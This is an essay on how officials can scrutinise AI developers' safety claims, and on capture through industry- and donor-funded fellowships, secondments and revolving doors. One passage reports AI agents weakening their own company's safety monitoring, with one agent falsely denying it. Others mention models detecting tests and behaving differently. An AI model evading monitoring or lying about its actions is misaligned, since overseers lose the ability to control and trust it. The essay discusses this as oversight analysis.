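The aide would need help judging the answer. The company might say that it read the model's reasoning for signs that the model had noticed the test, and found few. Someone who has run such tests would know how often a model notices without writing anything down, or that nobody is sure. They would also know which details to ask for, such as whether the testers worked on a version without safeguards and how long they kept trying after the first failures. Much like Collins with Barish, an official can question the result of an AI test but can't measure anything.

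A government that employs its own testers is better placed to judge developers' claims. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the institute's own evaluations of models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most officials elsewhere have to work from what the companies provide. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write that safety claims for AI "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". That is about right for the evidence a congressional aide usually has, though "entirely" is too strong given the British institute's work.

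Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI developers with the makers of cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, who can't simply certify their own products. They propose a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that opt in, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. The proposal targets the right weakness, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. It is less clear how it would handle companies that don't opt in. Until something like it exists, an aide can ask who chose the outside testers, who paid them, how long they had and whether they could publish without the company's permission. These questions require no knowledge of machine learning, and the answers help a good deal in deciding how much weight to give the result.

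### Facts inside the company

An outsider has no way to check some factual claims, such as DeepMind's figure of 88 per cent. A fluent official can ask what counts as a human contribution, and whether an engineer who approves a change with one click has made one. The answer could change the figure a lot, but the official can't count the code changes.

Developers have begun to offer more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in September 2026 that the company was willing to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. They would monitor its training, safety mechanisms and development work over a long period to check whether it kept its own commitments. OpenAI then said that it agreed and would support similar reviews, according to 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026).

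If companies let evaluators in, this would be a large improvement on reading safety reports. The evaluators would know the facts, but the official would still have to decide how far to believe them. That would depend mainly on whether the evaluators can report a broken promise to a regulator or a committee, or only to the company that let them in. An aide who hears about such an arrangement should first ask to see the confidentiality clause.

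Where a company doesn't offer access, a government needs legal powers, such as a committee's subpoena or the EU AI Office's right to demand documents. Fluency helps officials make these demands precise. A request for all documents about safety will produce a huge volume of paper. The House antitrust investigators received more than a million documents. An official who knows how developers work could instead ask for a list of every evaluation the company ran on a model in the two months before release, marking those it left out of the published report. That list would be short, and the company would find it hard to refuse without looking evasive.

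### Questions that divide researchers

Kavukcuoglu's remark bears on the biggest dispute in the field, which is whether AI that helps to build better AI will keep accelerating progress until it leaves people far behind. Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but the blogger who published the essay writes in an introduction that many AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists believe in this "fast takeoff". Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up markedly since the summer, that AI's growing part in AI research was an important reason, and that people's ability to understand and oversee these systems might fall behind. A month later DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own work.

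A fluent official still can't know who is right about the future, because the researchers don't know either, but can understand what they disagree about. In the example of the 100-day project, AI cut the time to 82 days by taking over nearly all the coding. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 80 days. Much of the disagreement is about those 80 days. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI will soon plan the experiments and interpret the results too. Sceptics can reply that training runs will still take time and that computing power is scarce. The official might ask each developer which parts of its work now take the most time, and whether AI has begun to do them. Developers can answer that today, unlike the question of whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and the official can ask again in six months.

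Officials also have to check that specialists actually disagree. President Mbeki mistook a few mavericks for one side of an active scientific debate. Naam is a futurist and novelist who has a good record of predicting the rise of solar power. That is a reason to read the essay, but it doesn't show that machine-learning researchers share its doubts. DeepMind's October finding is better evidence that some of them might. An official who knows several researchers could find out in an afternoon by calling them.

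A developer's motives don't show whether its claims are true, because a company can profit from a true claim. Some critics suspect that the large developers call for a slowdown because strict rules would burden smaller rivals more, and the critics may be right about some of these developers. But an official who dismissed Amodei's warning for that reason would also have to dismiss DeepMind's reassurance, which is just as convenient for the company, and would learn nothing about whether either is true.

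### Who decides what is acceptable?

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

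The weakest area for officials' purposes was *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company is willing to accept, which it should state as the likelihood and severity of a harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on it. Many described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no way to measure them. A company that names no tolerance still has one, because it stops adding safeguards at some point, but nobody outside the company can examine that choice.

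Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped to write the standard they measured companies against, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They looked at what companies had written down. Companies may do more or less than that, and some will have revised their frameworks since. The wording they quote is still worth an official's attention, because most of the companies said that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Under a California law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a breach. A company that promised only to consider a pause does not break that promise if it considers one briefly and continues development.

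Officials need the least help with claims that a safeguard is good enough, but they may be most inclined to defer on them, because these claims usually come at the end of a long technical document. An engineer can estimate that a safeguard fails in less than 1 per cent of attempts, but deciding whether that is good enough takes no engineering. That rate might be fine for a model that sometimes gives bad cooking advice, and intolerable for one that could help someone release a pathogen. Collins and his colleagues would put this judgement in the political phase of a decision, which belongs to people voters can remove.

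An official needs the company to state its position in a form that anyone can argue with. A safety framework should contain pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a stated level of a dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness, and if they can't, the company stops. An official can check a framework for both thresholds. Where one is missing, the official can ask what number the company uses internally and who has the authority to stop a release. Several companies also measured their risk against that of their competitors. Officials should look for such comparisons, because if every developer may be as risky as the next one, they can all become riskier together.

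### Is it enough to know whom to ask?

One could object that officials don't need to learn machine learning, since ministers have long relied on doctors, engineers and economists without learning their trades. On this view, officials only need to know whom to ask and what to demand.

The objection is right when secrecy is the only obstacle. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's method, which was a trade secret, so it required written warnings about the program's limits. But COMPAS is a statistical model that predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do, and any reviewer with statistical training and access could assess it, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). An official facing COMPAS should demand the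 method and give it to a statistician, which requires no fluency in machine learning.

Rost argues that disclosure loses its force as systems become more capable. If a model detects tests and adjusts its behaviour, an official with full access to its weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training logs might still not know how it will behave in use. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases that one person rated. The cases with the most advanced AI also had some of the weakest institutions, which could explain part of the pattern. Access surely still helps, since testers who can read a model's reasoning sometimes catch it remarking on the test.

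Knowing whom to ask is also a bigger requirement than it sounds. An official can easily get a list of professors with impressive titles, but it is much harder to know which of them has tested a model in the past year, or whose last three warnings came to nothing. Collins missed this kind of knowledge most when he lost touch with the physicists, so the objection assumes that officials already have much of what makes up fluency.

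An aide also needs to know enough to judge the reply. Suppose DeepMind answered the aide's questions by writing that "end-to-end acceleration" refers to the overall pace of progress, while Mr Kavukcuoglu was describing particular tasks. That would sound plausible, but it would not explain how AI's help with particular tasks could be a major factor in the gains if it hardly changed the overall pace. An aide who knew only what to ask would accept it as an answer.

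Rost uses an account of accountability by the scholar Mark Bovens in which an overseer must be able to learn what happened, make the other side justify it, and impose consequences. A good demand for information is enough for the first, but the other two require an overseer who can argue. The US Food and Drug Administration, which Rost rates "strong" for accountability, has reviewers who can still assess how most AI medical devices perform, advisory committees that meet in public, and the power to order a recall. Its officials know whom to ask and can tell when a manufacturer's reply is inadequate.

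The objection is weakest where the developer doesn't know the answer either. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An official would know exactly whom to ask and what to demand, but couldn't get an explanation because none exists yet.

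A fluent official could still partly assess OpenAI's statement. Over-persistence might explain why an agent disabled a monitor that got in the way of its task. It explains the agent's false denial less well, but models also give inaccurate accounts of their actions without any apparent purpose, so an official who has talked to researchers would know that the denial doesn't prove the agent was plotting. They would also know that the agent's own account of its reasons is poor evidence.

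The official could then ask questions that OpenAI can answer without understanding the cause. How did it discover the two cases, and would the same method have caught an agent that hid its actions better? Can an agent still change the settings of the system that monitors it? Engineers can remove that ability without knowing why an agent used it, and a government tester could check that they had. If OpenAI said that removing it would make the agents much less useful, the real disagreement would be about how much risk to accept in return for useful agents. A legislator can legitimately take a position on that before researchers have finished explaining the cause.

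## Do training and funding tie officials to the people they are meant to question?

An official who can question OpenAI about its agents probably learned how by talking with people who build such agents. If officials spent as long among AI researchers as Collins spent among physicists, they would spend much of that time with developers' current or former staff, and would pick up opinions along with the language. When Collins learned to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist, he also learned that nobody in the field bothered to read Joseph Weber's later papers. Picking up that attitude probably did little harm in physics, but AI researchers may share opinions about how much risk is worth taking.

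Officials might go easy on a developer because they have come to see things as its engineers do, because they hope to work there, or because someone with an interest in the outcome pays their salary. Critics tend to call all three capture, but no single remedy would fix them all. A fellow paid entirely from taxes could still want a job at OpenAI, and one who would never work there could still have learned to think as its staff do.

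### Learning an outlook

The effect of immersion on officials' opinions is the hardest of these to show. A researcher would have to ask officials their views on AI before and after long contact with specialists, and compare them with colleagues who had none. Most existing evidence is about who arranges the contact.

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, and some of the aides worked for members who would help decide whether to do so. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge, 2026) reported that another nonprofit, whose members include lobbyists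 for OpenAI, has paid for senior aides to visit companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London.

A trip like this is too short to make anybody fluent in machine learning. Lobbyists are also the wrong people to learn from, because they present one side's assumptions and rarely know which results the engineers distrust.

Like companies, researchers who worry about AI catastrophe have an outlook to pass on, and they form a community with its own conferences, jobs and donors. An official who learned about AI only from them might question a developer closely about biological weapons but never ask whether its model treats job applicants fairly. The dispute about the Horizon Fellowship centres on this possibility.

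### The dispute over Horizon

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped to create in 2022 with nearly $3 million. The three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

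Critics made two accusations that are hard to reconcile. One was that the money came from people close to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. An Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and the funder's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. The other was that Open Philanthropy, which is close to the effective altruism movement, would turn Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and the loss of privacy.

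Fellows who served the companies would presumably want lighter rules than fellows who feared catastrophe. But Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing rule meant to prevent catastrophe would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors, because only a few companies could meet its terms. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that such rules would burden the largest companies and leave small ones alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to license developers, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing. Raji could be right about the effect of licensing, but her argument doesn't show that the donors wanted that effect.

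Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which their backers could gain. His principle would apply even if no fellow had done anything wrong, just as a judge steps aside from a relative's case. But donors usually pay for fellows in subjects they care about, so applying it strictly could keep a health foundation's fellows away from health policy.

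Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page on the fellowship.

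The document doesn't contradict Zwetsloot, because considering such candidates is different from requiring them. But an advert that mentions catastrophic risks will attract people who worry about them, and a programme can end up with a common outlook without rejecting anybody for their opinions. If Horizon surveyed applicants anonymously about their views on AI risk and published separate results for those it accepted and those it rejected, outsiders could judge this much better than from assurances.

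Politico showed that the fellows were well placed to influence legislation. It did not report any donor telling a fellow what to do, and the offices that answered said their senators made the decisions, though any office would say that. A senator with one adviser on a technical subject depends heavily on that person, whether or not a donor has given instructions.

### What has changed since 2023

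Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles donors and nonprofits. That month David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, in Fortune). In September 2026 Fox News reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI, and that critics accused its network of a coordinated campaign to shape policy (Mizell, 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*).

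The complaint has largely changed direction. In 2023 critics feared that the money would entrench the big AI companies, and now the administration thinks it holds the industry back. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that others see the attack on effective altruism as a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI. The critics' and the administration's complaints are mostly about what the donors believe, and neither helps an office much in judging whether its own fellow gives good advice.

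The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from late 2025, quotes Stretton in the same words as Politico did two years earlier, so his objection there is not a second finding. The article's new material concerns export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another as researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips.

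Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many people in Congress who worry about China's army want the same controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so the bill is weak evidence of a donor's influence. The Examiner also reported that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, and that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

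Horizon told the Examiner that its donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum". Public records can't confirm this. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. Another 59 per cent came through bodies such as the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which don't have to name the donors whose money they pass on. In 2024 that share was about 97 per cent. Those donors may be varied, or Moskovitz may still be prominent among them.

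Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who want specific policy outcomes, Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The rule is sensible but easy to satisfy, because a donor who expects to like what the fellows will do doesn't need to ask for anything. Horizon also says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs.

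### When technology companies pay

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate in October 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid about 35 per cent of the cost. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies, to ask for money. One fellow worked for the Senate Banking Committee, and Stretton said that most people would object if Bank of America paid for the committee's staff.

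These companies had a more direct interest than Open Philanthropy, because they sold the products that the Senate was thinking of regulating. As precautions, AAAS chose the fellows itself, gave the companies no say in where they went, and raised most of the money elsewhere. A fellow paid partly by five competitors also has less reason to please any one of them, but this doesn't help on questions where the five agree, such as whether to regulate at all.

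Mundie defended the arrangement by saying that people who want good policy should talk to those who do the work. He is right that officials become fluent through these conversations, but Congress can talk to OpenAI's engineers without OpenAI helping to pay congressional staff.

TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and had given up corporate funding by 2023. Its founder, Travis Moore, argued that fellows who know technology are better able to resist companies. That is plausible, and supervisors praised them for it, but the same knowledge makes fellows more attractive to the companies. TechCongress also has ties to the wider network of donors. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 that Horizon gave to TechCongress and $150,000 that it gave to AAAS. An office that checks only which programme sent its fellow could miss the original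 source of some of the money.

Britain has gone further by letting people work in government while another organisation employs them. Staff of the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty have worked inside the department that makes AI policy, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026). The Blair institute hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent that person back to the department to do the same job. Shone calls this a potential loophole in rules meant to stop former officials from using their connections to lobby.

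Secondments like these combine the problems of money and career. A TechCongress fellow has usually left their last employer and may not want to return, but a secondee's employer will decide on their next promotion and will know how the department treated it during the secondment. Secondees do bring current knowledge of the work, which fellows lose as the year goes on. A department that wants that knowledge should at least assign secondees to subjects in which their employer has nothing to sell.

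### Moving between government and companies

AI companies hired many former officials in 2026. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes a professor who warned of a possible conflict of interest. According to the Chinese financial site East Money, by October Anthropic had taken on at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them as a board member, and OpenAI at least three. Former Biden officials have also joined the industry, and the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has kept a list of them since August (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*).

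*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that companies hire these officials to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Companies presumably expect something in return for the salary. But a list of officials who moved to industry can't show whether they were lenient while in office, because it leaves out those who were just as lenient and stayed in government.

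A British case shows the conflict more plainly, because the two jobs overlapped. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a job at Anthropic managing its international affairs. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* reports that the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the government, and that the following week he said he would leave ARIA. He stayed until 6 November at the government's request, with safeguards. For those two months, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the chair of an agency that licensed Anthropic's technology was also the Anthropic executive who dealt with governments.

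Testers move both into and out of government. UK AISI advertises that its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (AISI). Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become a research director there, and writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he later left for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit. His is only one example of a former tester choosing something other than a company job.

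Horizon's fellows seem even less likely to end up at a developer, since by Horizon's count more than nine in ten go on to policy or government roles. But Open Philanthropy funded two of the organizations that hosted them. In 2023 it was almost the only funder of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to which it had given $97 million, and it gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year. A fellow who wanted a career in AI policy might therefore have been careful not to offend Open Philanthropy, even if somebody else had paid the salary.

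### What happened at other regulators

Economists have studied these career incentives for longer in finance, patents and medicines. Their findings conflict, in ways that are useful for AI.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had fought their cases more aggressively than the other lawyers, judging by measures such as how much money each case recovered and whether it named the chief executive. We would expect the opposite if they had been trying to please future employers by going easy on companies. Law firms want people who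 know how to win such cases, and a record of winning them is the best evidence of that skill.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest when those firms were recruiting. The patents also seem to have been worse, since later inventors cited them less. This pattern fits the idea that examiners were thinking about future jobs, and it is hard to explain by friendship with one firm.

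One likely reason for the difference is that a lawyer's success in court is public, while almost nobody notices when an examiner wrongly grants a patent. AI testers could be in either position. A tester who publishes a weakness in a famous model gains a reputation that every developer will pay for, so ambition makes the tester stricter. A tester whose reports stay secret can impress only colleagues and the company tested. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing its reports may therefore have weakened one of its protections against capture, regardless of how much influence the White House has over the reports.

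Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* reports that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency went on to work for or advise drug companies. Bien and Prasad did not test whether those reviewers had been more lenient, and few employers outside industry need their expertise.

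Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) tested for bias among the outside experts who vote on drugs at the FDA's advisory committees. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* covers nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties. Members who also had ties to that company's competitors showed no such bias. Experts with many ties may differ in other ways, such as being more senior, so the ties may not explain the result. But it suggests that a regulator should worry most about advisers with ties to only one company.

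None of these researchers studied people who learn a field by talking with its members. The lawyers, examiners and reviewers were trained before they took the job, so the studies are more relevant to how careers and money influence officials than to how training shapes their outlook.

### Which remedies would work?

Public funding would remove the donor, but it would not stop aides from wanting to work at Anthropic. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third can. Funding those jobs would let Congress keep people it has already tried out. Critics and defenders of fellowships mostly support this. Zwetsloot has said he hopes that programmes like Horizon's will become unnecessary, and Kevin Kosar, who regards private fellowships as broadly positive, asked Transformer why Congress relies on the technology industry for people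 it could hire itself. Representative Moran's plan to recruit an AI adviser to his own staff is a small start, and Irwin reports that other members may follow.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and would help in the meantime. David Skaggs, who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for it in 2023. To be useful, it would have to name the funders behind the intermediaries as well as the programme. An office could publish a short statement for each fellow listing the source of the salary, the last employer, any shares in AI companies and any promise of a job to return to. Colleagues would then know when to ask for another opinion, but not how far to discount the fellow's advice, because judging that takes technical knowledge they lack.

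Recusal rules, which keep people out of decisions in which they have an interest, can be too broad. A rule that kept every Horizon fellow off AI policy would defeat the purpose of having them. It seems better to bar fellows from matters that mainly affect a company in which they hold shares or one that has promised them a job. Testing bodies have a harder choice, since a researcher who came from OpenAI may be the best person to find faults in its models. They could have someone from another background check that researcher's work, and require new staff to sell their shares, as UK AISI's chair did with his.

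Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they take certain jobs or contact their old colleagues. American law bars highly paid congressional aides from lobbying their former office or committee for a year. That rule is reasonable, and governments could extend it to fellows and secondees whatever their pay. Banning testers from later working for developers would be a mistake, because many join government temporarily and would not come if they couldn't return to industry. It would also deprive companies of people who know how a government tests models.

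These rules would do little about a shared outlook, because an official with no shares, donor or job offer may still have heard only one side. If Collins had known only Barish's friends, and not Bob Spero's worries, he might have had nothing to ask. Officials can address this by spending time with researchers who disagree, including people at rival companies, academics who study AI's present harms, and engineers who left a developer unhappily. The Office of Technology Assessment used to arrange this for its staff by putting opposed experts in one room. An official can do it alone by taking objections from one group to the next and asking for an answer.
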